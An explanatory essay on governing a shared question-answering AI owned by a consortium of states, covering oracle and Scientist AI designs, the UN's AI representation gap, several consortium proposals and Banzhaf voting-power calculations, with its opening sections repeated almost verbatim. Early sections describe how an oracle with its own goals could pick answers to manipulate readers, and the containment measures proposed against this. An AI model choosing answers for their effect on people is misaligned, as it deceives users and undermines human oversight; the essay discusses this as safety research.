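# Who Would Have a Voice in Governing a Shared Advisory AI: Non-Member States and the Global South

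## What a shared advisory AI is and what a voice in it would mean

An advisory AI is an AI system, assumed to outperform human experts, that only answers questions. It does not send messages, move money or operate machinery, and people decide for themselves what to do with its answers. The technical literature calls such a system an oracle. A company or a single government could own one, or a group of states could own and control one jointly as a consortium. The states with a vote in the consortium are its members, and any other state is a non-member, even if the consortium lets its officials use the AI.

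No such consortium exists, so any claim about how one would treat outsiders is an inference. The available evidence is research on question-answering AI, a handful of written proposals for AI projects shared between states, and the long record of international bodies that share other things, such as satellites, loans and medicines.

### From the oracle to the Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the worry that a machine far more intelligent than people would have great power over the future and might have flawed goals, and that nobody had found a general way to prevent this. An oracle would have far fewer ways to do harm, but the paper finds that even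 this narrow design presents considerable challenges. People act on an oracle's answers, so one with goals of its own could choose answers for their effect on the reader. Later designs tried to remove the motive or the means to do this. In one, the oracle computes its answer on the assumption that nobody will ever read it. In another, the designers cap how much information an answer can carry.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, has since led an attempt to build a system that has no goals to begin with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. The design is meant to provide intelligence without agency.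 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into affordances (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness (whether it favours some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They want to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

In outline, developers first relabel the training text, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "a certain person wrote, on a certain date, that the Earth is flat". The relabelled sentence is true even though the original is false, and the system has to work out what state of the world best explains why people wrote what they wrote. Developers then train a predictor to estimate the probability that any given statement is true, given the context the user supplies. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by correctly updating prior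 beliefs on all the data. Training doesn't use any information about what happened after an answer was given. Bengio's group calls this consequence invariance and relies heavily on it in the safety case, reasoning that if training never rewards an answer for its effects, it doesn't push the predictor towards manipulating anyone.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a mathematical argument. Under stated assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors across many answers, and nothing in the training selects for them. I think this is the best-developed case for an advisor so far, though it is theoretical.

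## What a shared advisory AI is and what a voice in it would mean

An advisory AI is an artificial intelligence system, assumed to outperform human experts, that only answers questions. It does not send messages, move money or operate machinery, and people decide for themselves what to do with its answers. The technical literature calls such a system an oracle, but a plainer name is the advisor. A company or a single government could own one, or a group of states could own and control one jointly as a consortium. The consortium's members are the states with a vote in it, so a state without a vote is a non-member even if the consortium lets its officials use the advisor.

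No consortium of states shares an advisory AI today. Any claim about how one would treat outsiders is therefore an inference from research on question-answering AI, a few written proposals for AI projects shared between states, and the long record of international bodies that share other things, such as satellites and loans.

### From the oracle to the Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea out of concern that a machine far more intelligent than people would have great power over the future and might have flawed goals. Preventing such flaws had proved harder than researchers expected. An oracle has fewer ways to do harm, but the paper found that even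 this narrow design presents considerable challenges. People read the answers and act on them, so an oracle with goals of its own could choose answers for their effect on the reader. One later design tried to remove the motive by having the oracle compute its answer on the assumption that nobody will read it. Another tried to remove the means by capping how much information an answer can carry.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, has since led an attempt to build a system that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called it the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions and attaches a probability to each answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency into affordances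 (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness (whether it favours some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They want high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

In rough outline, developers first relabel the training text, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "a certain person wrote, on a certain date, that the Earth is flat". The relabelled sentence is true even though the original is false, and the system has to infer what state of the world best explains why people wrote what they wrote. Developers then train a predictor to estimate the probability that any given statement is true in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by starting from prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data. The consequences of an answer never feed back into training, a property Bengio's group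 calls consequence invariance. The safety case depends heavily on this property, because training that never rewards an answer for its effects does not push the predictor towards manipulating anyone.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned this into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors across many answers and nothing in the training selects for them. The argument is still theoretical, and they specify what the relabelling step must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. It also does not cover misuse by the people who deploy the predictor, which is the main worry for a non-member state.

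The developer is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. According to Fortune (2026), its backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, and it has appointed a board and a global advisory council. No group of states owns it. LawZero also intends to build more than an advisor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the mathematical paper, describes agentic systems built on top of the predictor as a current direction of its research. A consortium that wanted its advisor to remain only an advisor would have to make that decision and uphold it over time.

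### Why states might share one, and what control of it gives

Cost is the most obvious reason to share an advisory AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. The *Blueprint* argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies could build frontier models, and that these states need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty.

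The other reason to share an advisory AI is fear of a single owner. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) called for multilateral governance so that no individual, company or government could use superhuman AI for its own benefit, and suggested a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) listed the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk. These arguments cover AI in general, including systems that act, and it is an inference that they would lead states to share an advisor. However, states might find it easier to agree on a system that only answers questions.

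Control over the questions gives power even if the system never acts. With superhuman AI, Bengio wrote, "whoever dictates those questions and goals could exploit that intellectual power" to plan better than other human organisations and to strengthen themselves at others' expense. The advisor has no goals, so its answers serve whatever goal the question contains. The asker also supplies the means to act, such as budgets, armies, patents or market share, so the same answer is worth more to a strong state than to a weak one. A state that asks what to do, does it, reports the result and asks again has in effect built an agent that acts through the state. Bengio described the technical version of this in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. If someone asks an honest predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then takes the action most likely to succeed, the predictor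 has become a policy for acting. Making the advisor safer does not reduce the power of those entitled to ask and, if anything, increases it, because honest and accurate advice is more useful.

In a hypothetical case, a consortium member that grows more rice than it eats has a poor harvest, and prices rise at home. Its trade ministry asks the advisor how best to restrict exports, including whether to use a tax, quota or ban, which month to start, and which buyers to exempt. With a system of Bengio's kind, the ministry would describe each option, ask for the probability that the retail price stays below some ceiling until the next harvest, and choose the option with the highest probability. The restriction steadies prices at home, but less rice reaches the world market, and importing states outside the consortium pay more.

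Nobody has misused the advisor in the usual sense, and it has not malfunctioned. Governments also restrict food exports without any AI, so the advisor accounts only for whatever loss a better-aimed restriction adds. It could even reduce the importers' loss, since a well-designed tax may hurt foreign buyers less than a panicked ban. The ministry might have received a different answer if it had asked how to protect its own consumers with the least harm to importers, but the importers had no part in choosing the question.

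### Voice, access and benefit

Voice is a recognised role in deciding how the advisor is run, access is permission to use it, and benefit is a share of the gains it produces. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, gives an example of each. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models would get access, in the form of cheap, restricted use of the system through an API (a software connection), and benefit, in the form of equity set aside for them. Voice would be a seat on the board of governors, which only countries with more than 1% of the investment would hold, so a country that invested nothing could have access and benefit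 without voice.

Other writers also distinguish voice from access and benefit. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) treats voice in governance and access to capabilities as separate aims, each with its own obstacles. The proposal for a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists the distribution of AI's benefits and a process for legitimate decisions as different objectives. Contributors to Tech Policy Press go further, arguing that benefit-sharing can reinforce the concentration of power it seems to reduce. Their worry fits the rice case. An importing state with access could ask the advisor where to buy replacement grain, and one with a share of the benefits could use its dividend to help pay the higher bill. Both would be better off than with nothing, but neither could have proposed that the advisor decline to help restrict food exports, or that the exporter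 first give notice to its customers.

Having a voice can mean having a vote, but it can also mean having the right to speak before a decision or to demand reasons after it, which gives a smaller role in the decision.

### What there is to decide

"How the advisor is run" covers at least seven decisions, and a state could have a voice in some and none in others.

- Who may ask? The consortium could admit questions from member governments only, or also from non-members, UN agencies and universities. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to a Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation, but think a safe public version feasible if users can ask only factual questions and none about how people or other agents would behave. The rice question turns on how traders and foreign governments will react, so a public version of that sort would probably turn it away. Members might keep a fuller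 version for themselves.

- Which questions does the advisor refuse? Here the mathematics has a political setting built into it. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the answer goes out with the log-odds if it does not (for a probability *p*, the log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)). If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system returns no prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it. The difference is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer and a threshold of 1 releases it. The mathematics does not fix the threshold, or settle whether a price spike in someone else's country counts as harm at all. Somebody has to choose.

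- Who sees the answers? Secrecy leaves importers unprepared, but publication has its own cost. A published forecast of scarce rice could set off hoarding and so help bring the scarcity about, a problem that researchers call performative prediction.

- How do developers train and update the system? The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues holds relative to what the training data can reveal, so a hazard that the data barely record is one the guardrail may miss. Adan and colleagues list English-centred data among the barriers that poorer regions face. Put together, these suggest that an advisor could be worst at foreseeing harm in the places with the least say over its data.

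- How large is the budget, who pays it, and what does it buy?

- Which states may join, and on what terms?

- Who can shut it down? In Forethought's plan, the leadership of every founding member has access to kill switches in the data centres. Countries that join later do not get them.

Of these decisions, a rice-importing country would gain most from a say in refusals and in who sees the answers, and it could probably do without a say in the budget. Forethought reserves its strictest voting rule for changes to the system's basic aims, releases of the model itself, and deployment, because it thinks these are where the strongest member most needs to be checked.

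### Non-members and the Global South

Some non-members could be rich states such as Switzerland or Norway, which might stay out by choice or wait years for an invitation. Most, however, would probably come from the Global South, the mostly lower- and middle-income states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These states are also the ones most often missing from the bodies that now set rules for AI. "Global South" is a political label with disputed boundaries. China often aligns itself with the group, yet by the *Blueprint*'s count it holds the second-largest share of the world's computing capacity. Adan and colleagues instead use "Global AI Majority" for the population of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. This grouping includes some Europeans and leaves out China, and the researchers stress its diversity.

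The Global South includes states as different as India and Chad. India has more than 1.4 billion people, nuclear weapons and a large software industry, so a consortium might well want it as a member. Chad is landlocked, has far fewer people, ranks near the bottom of the UN's Human Development Index, and has little computing power or capital to offer. Interests within the group can also conflict. India is the world's largest rice exporter, and in July 2023 it banned exports of non-basmati white rice to hold down prices at home. India would more likely be the state asking the AI about such a ban than one harmed by it, so a seat for India, or for any one large state chosen to represent the Global South, would not by itself give rice importers a voice.

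## The representation gap counted by the United Nations

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which counts the states that take part in making international rules for AI. The Body's 39 members came from 33 countries and served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all seven of the initiatives the Body sampled, and 118 were party to none. The Body called this a representation gap. In the press release for the report, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), officials warned that most people could have to live with the effects of AI "without their having any say".

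### How the Advisory Body counted

The Body sampled initiatives that governments had set up outside the UN and that spanned more than one region:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- the Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
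- the G7 Ministers' Statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second summit (2024)

The seven states party to all the initiatives the Body counted were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the initiative's documents, and membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The Body left out UN initiatives and purely regional ones, such as the African Union's own.

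All but one of the 118 absent states belonged to three of the UN's five regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Of the 75 states that had joined any of the seven initiatives, 44 had joined only one or two.

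The Body also described two other gaps. The coordination gap is the lack of a reliable way to keep the various initiatives, including the UN's own, compatible. The implementation gap is the difference between what governments and companies promise and what they do.

### What the count measures

The count of seven states party to all the sampled initiatives is less informative than it looks, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers and the G7 has only seven members. Dropping that statement from the sample would not change the count of 118 states party to none, because the G7 states all belong to the other six initiatives.

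However, the figure of 118 depends heavily on leaving out the UN's own documents. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly, so if its resolutions had been counted, almost no state would have been absent. The Body excluded these documents openly and deliberately, and it is reasonable to ask which states the smaller groups leave out. But counting this way also helps the case for giving the UN a larger role, which the Body went on to recommend.

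A state can also be party to an initiative without influencing it, for example by signing a finished declaration. The Body offered some indirect evidence on influence. Its members noted that the main initiatives did little to address several topics that matter to particular regions, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. They took this as a sign of under-representation. That may be so, though governments also have other reasons to keep military AI off an agenda.

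The largest limit of the count here is that all seven initiatives concern rules, principles or shared statements about AI, and none gives its parties control of an AI system. Italy was party to all seven, but that gave it no seat on the board of the company that runs ChatGPT. The count therefore cannot show how many states a consortium would leave out, though it supports a rough inference. If 118 states were missing from documents that take almost no resources to endorse, a consortium that requires members to contribute compute or capital would probably leave out at least as many. The inference is rough because the G7 is closed to these states whatever resources they have. A consortium might recruit more widely if it needed electricity, data or diplomatic support from states that the G7 has never had reason to invite.

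### A vote in the General Assembly

Since the count, the states outside these clubs have made their largest gains in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created two bodies that the Advisory Body had recommended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it.

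The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. The Assembly asked for balanced geographic representation but reserved no seats for any region. The firmest safeguards are that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

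According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Secretary-General António Guterres drew up the first list of Panel members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. When the Assembly took up the list in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN press service's report, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing states at the UN, regretted the call for a vote and asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to an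 expert whom Russia had nominated.

This was a real decision, and countries outside the AI clubs took part on equal terms. The country with the most AI computing capacity opposed the list and lost, because computing capacity gives a country no extra votes in the Assembly. Even so, 72 of the 193 member states recorded neither a vote nor an abstention. Those that voted could only accept or reject the whole list.

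They were also exercising little power. The Panel synthesises existing research in one summary report a year, with shorter briefs on particular themes, and the Assembly required the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution does not let the Panel test a system or demand documents from its owner. The Panel could summarise what the consortium published about a shared advisor's refusals or errors, but it would have little to summarise if the consortium published nothing. The resolution also confines the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, so a member's questions about its army would fall outside their remit.

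### Signatures and speeches

The other openings since 2024 have let outsiders be heard. The largest by number of signatures was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed its final declaration. Only 75 states had joined any of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, so if all 86 countries are UN members, at least 11 of them had joined none. The summit's themes included wider access to AI resources, a priority for many developing states.

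The declaration committed its signatories to little. It "took note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading access to AI. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes the head of the American delegation telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States signed anyway, having refused to sign the previous year's statement in Paris. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that the text suited AI companies, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and a possible basis for binding ones. If the Advisory Body repeated its count with New Delhi included, the representation gap would shrink noticeably, even though no state would have gained control over an AI system.

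The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It can last no more than two days a year, and governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. For the Geneva meeting they came from Estonia and El Salvador. Choosing topics gives the co-chairs modest power over the agenda, but their summary is not binding. The Advisory Body had wanted the Dialogue to meet twice a year and states to use it to share reports of serious AI incidents voluntarily.

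Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026). The number is close to 118 but measures something else, and it is hard to accept literally. If 111 member states had never discussed AI before July, at most 82 had, yet 86 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. He may have meant that the 111 had never sat in a forum dedicated to AI governance. Attendance in Geneva was still clearly much broader than in the clubs that the Advisory Body sampled.

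The second Dialogue could give these states more. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

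Developing states have said that they want more than a hearing. At a UN Security Council session on AI in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters account in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to their being given standards they had not adequately helped to write. In the terms used for the advisor, she was saying that access is no substitute for voice. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who control frontier models (the most capable AI systems), attended the session, but the ministers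 had no vote on what either company does.

### What came out of Bridgetown

In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and military uses of AI were off the agenda. The summit still issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. These are mostly requests for access and benefit, and meeting them depends on the goodwill of whoever has the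 money and the chips.

The emphasis on capacity is practical, because a government without people who can examine an AI system would struggle to use a vote on one. Capacity may therefore be necessary for a real voice, though it is not sufficient. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital incidents and low-income countries have six.

At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Gill had earlier described the proposal as a framework on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Its oversight could still matter to non-members if it covered the owners of powerful models, but states have yet to negotiate whether it will.

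Smaller groups of states are also making their own proposals. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, and fewer than 20 states had backed a similar French call. Both had attracted far fewer governments than the looser New Delhi text. The calls were newer, which may explain part of the difference, but broad agreement may also be easiest when little is at stake. China has separately proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

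The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the boldest demand at Bridgetown. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. This would let a small state make a decision without anyone else's consent, but the decision would cover only the model's use in that state. If a rice-importing state had the same right over a shared advisor, it could stop its own ministries from consulting the advisor, but an exporting state could still ask it how best to restrict rice exports.

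## Who votes if votes follow compute or capital

The kill switch Mottley wanted would work only within a state's own borders. To influence what a shared advisor does for other governments, a state would need a say in the consortium's decisions, most obviously a vote. The written proposals closest to such a consortium give control mainly to the states that supply the money, computing power or chips. Three of them are plans for building AI in general and a fourth is a plan for halting its development, so applying any of them to an advisor is an inference.

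### What four proposals offer outsiders

Forethought has the most detailed plan, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the international project that built the first global satellite system. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founding members would hold 15% between them: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Forethought reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without the project's permission or attacked its members. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would get no votes.

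Most decisions need a simple majority, and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty's major decisions include the system's aims, release and deployment, the choice of company to build the AI, whether to exclude a would-be member, whether a country is in good standing, and changes to the treaty itself. Non-members get access and benefits only if they are in good standing, and the others lose all AI-related trade. Forethought describes its core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while leaving the United States in charge from day to day.

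Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would have companies control AI and let people anywhere in the world buy shares in them. As an illustration, he describes a company with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. Anyone in the world might buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders. Bostrom also suggests a possible limit of 20% on the holdings of any single foreign country, which would not stop the host country's citizens from holding a majority.

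A government that owns no shares would still have some influence under Bostrom's model. It could regulate the company's products at home, lobby the host government, and use whatever rights an international agreement gave it. If the company were a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a public purpose, the government could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, a government could seize any of the company's data centres on its territory, but few poor states would have any. Bostrom concedes that each person in a lower-income country would have very little influence.

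*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the South Korean university KAIST with institutions in Canada, Britain, Germany and elsewhere, proposes a partnership of mid-sized states but does not include a voting rule. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their licences and access would grow with their contributions, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They could still choose a different rule for votes. The plan favours quick decisions by appointed leaders, overseen by member states. Outsiders might take part as research partners.

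An endnote to the *Blueprint* gives one reason non-members might gain access to the AI even without a vote. A state that controls a technology alone has little reason to share it, whereas several owners with different interests would find it harder to maintain a total ban. This depends on the voting rule, because if the owners needed a two-thirds majority to let outsiders use the AI, disagreement among them would keep outsiders out.

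The fourth proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty whose executive council starts with two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Inspectors from both countries must also approve, in writing, any training run above a fairly modest size. The council may invite other states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

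Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may negotiate seats later, and they prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. The council's members fund the agreement's regular budget, but they hold their seats because they lead in AI. In Forethought's plan, by contrast, states get votes by investing.

### Voting share and voting power

A member's voting share is the percentage of votes it holds. Its voting power is how often its vote decides the outcome, and the two can differ greatly. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is a standard measure of voting power. To calculate it, list every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical in a combination if the others could not pass the proposal without it. If *ηᵢ* is the number of winning combinations in which member *i* is critical, and there are *n*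 members, then

*βᵢ* = *ηᵢ* / (*η₁* + *η₂* + … + *ηₙ*)

Suppose members A, B and C hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, and in each pair both members are critical. If all three agree, nobody is critical, because any two would have been enough. Each member is therefore critical twice and has an index of one-third, so C, with 2% of the votes, has as much power as A.

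If three points move from B to A, the shares become 52%, 46% and 2%. A can then pass anything alone, and B and C cannot pass anything without A, so A's index rises to 100% and the others' fall to zero.

### The Forethought numbers

The United States has the same 52% in Forethought's plan, so it decides every ordinary vote, however the other shares are divided. A state that bought 10% of the project would supply at least a tenth of the money but never change the result of an ordinary vote. Forethought intends this because it thinks American control makes the plan more feasible and its decisions faster.

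A major decision requires two-thirds of the vote, or 66.7%. The nine founders hold 67%, so they can pass any major decision without outside votes. Everyone else holds 33%, a third of a point short of what they would need to block one. The United States can block a major decision by itself, because all the other holders together have only 48%.

Under Forethought's summary, at least two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, a condition that the draft treaty leaves out. The table gives the Banzhaf index of each group with and without that condition. It assumes that the members of each group vote together, that only states buy the shares for sale, and that the reserved shares carry votes.

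| Group | Share of equity | Power in ordinary votes | Power in major votes, draft treaty | Power in major votes, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| States that buy shares | 23% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Reserved for good standing | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the draft treaty, the buyers have as much power in major votes as the eight smaller founders, although they hold more shares. The United States can reach two-thirds with either group. The founders' condition removes the buyers' power, because no combination can then win without the smaller founders, and the founders together need nobody else. The reserved shares have no power in any of these cases. They raise the American 52% to only 62%, and any combination that reaches two-thirds with them would also reach it without them.

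Outsiders would matter more if the founders disagreed, though the founders are close allies. Forethought does not specify how the eight smaller founders divide their 15%. If they divided it equally, each would hold just under 1.9%, and a single dissenter would leave the other eight founders, including the United States, with 65.1%. They would then need about 1.5 points from buyers or countries in good standing.

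The shares that companies buy could change the result again, because they carry no votes. If the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares, every point that companies buy raises the American percentage of the vote. Once companies own 22 of the 23 points, 78 voting points remain, and the United States holds 52 of them, which is exactly two-thirds. It could then make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty and rulings on which countries are in good standing. It would also have two-thirds at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, if unsold shares were left out of the total. The founders' condition in Forethought's summary would be the only remaining voting rule that could stop it.

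If the rule counts all equity instead, shares without votes have the same effect as votes against every proposal. With companies holding all 23 points, the United States could not pass a major decision without the support of other founders, because the reserved shares would bring it only to 62%. The draft treaty does not specify which count applies.

### What the reserved shares are worth

Forethought would distribute half of the reserved 10% equally among countries and half according to population. If all 184 UN member states outside the founding group are in good standing and share it, each gets about 0.027% from the equal half. Chad, with roughly 21 million people, gets another 0.014% from the population half, for a total of about 0.04%. India, with nearly 1.5 billion of the 7.5 billion people in those states, gets about 0.98% from the population half, for a total of about 1.01%.

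Chad would have about 0.04% and India almost exactly 1%, the share needed for a seat on the project's board. India's share would fall to about 0.9% if the founders also drew on the reserve, and would rise to about 1.2% if China lost its good standing. But the board rule counts investment, and a country gets reserved equity without investing, so the rule, taken literally, would deny India a seat too.

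A country could buy a seat on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of a project of that size would be $10 billion. The 23% for sale has room for at most 22 more seats, or fewer if companies buy some of it. Even a founder could miss out on a seat. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold only about 0.2%.

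It is also unclear whether the reserved shares carry votes. The draft treaty generally gives votes in proportion to equity and expressly withholds them only from companies and individuals. Since the reserve is equity, this suggests that every country in good standing has a small vote. However, the treaty's list of benefits gives non-members a fraction of the profits and only members "influence over the decisions". The note's summary also describes the governance structure as the board, which has no place for a holder of 0.04%. The reserve therefore looks more like a dividend than a vote. Even the dividend depends on the founders, who can decide between them that a country is no longer in good standing.

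### If compute set the votes

A consortium could also allot votes by computing power, but computing power is harder to count than money. The *Blueprint*'s shares for the United States (75%) and China (15%) are based on May 2025 estimates of GPU cluster performance by location from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. (GPUs are the chips that most developers use to train AI.) The *Blueprint*'s chart of clusters in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Even allowing for the different dates of the two counts and the countries missing from the chart, the national shares come from a small sample.

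Newer data count chips by owner instead of by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total American share must be somewhat higher, since other American companies own chips too. Epoch AI cautions that it has no complete breakdown of owners and assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other" customers.

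China's share is less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put it at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives reason for doubt, estimating that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

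These disagreements would not change who controls the votes. On either measure, the United States would have more than two-thirds, enough to pass ordinary and major decisions alone. Its Banzhaf index would be 100%, while China's would be zero despite having the second-largest share. Under Europe 2031's assumptions for 2031, the United States would have about 69%, still enough to decide alone. Forethought's 52% would therefore be a concession by the United States, since it would have a larger share if votes followed compute.

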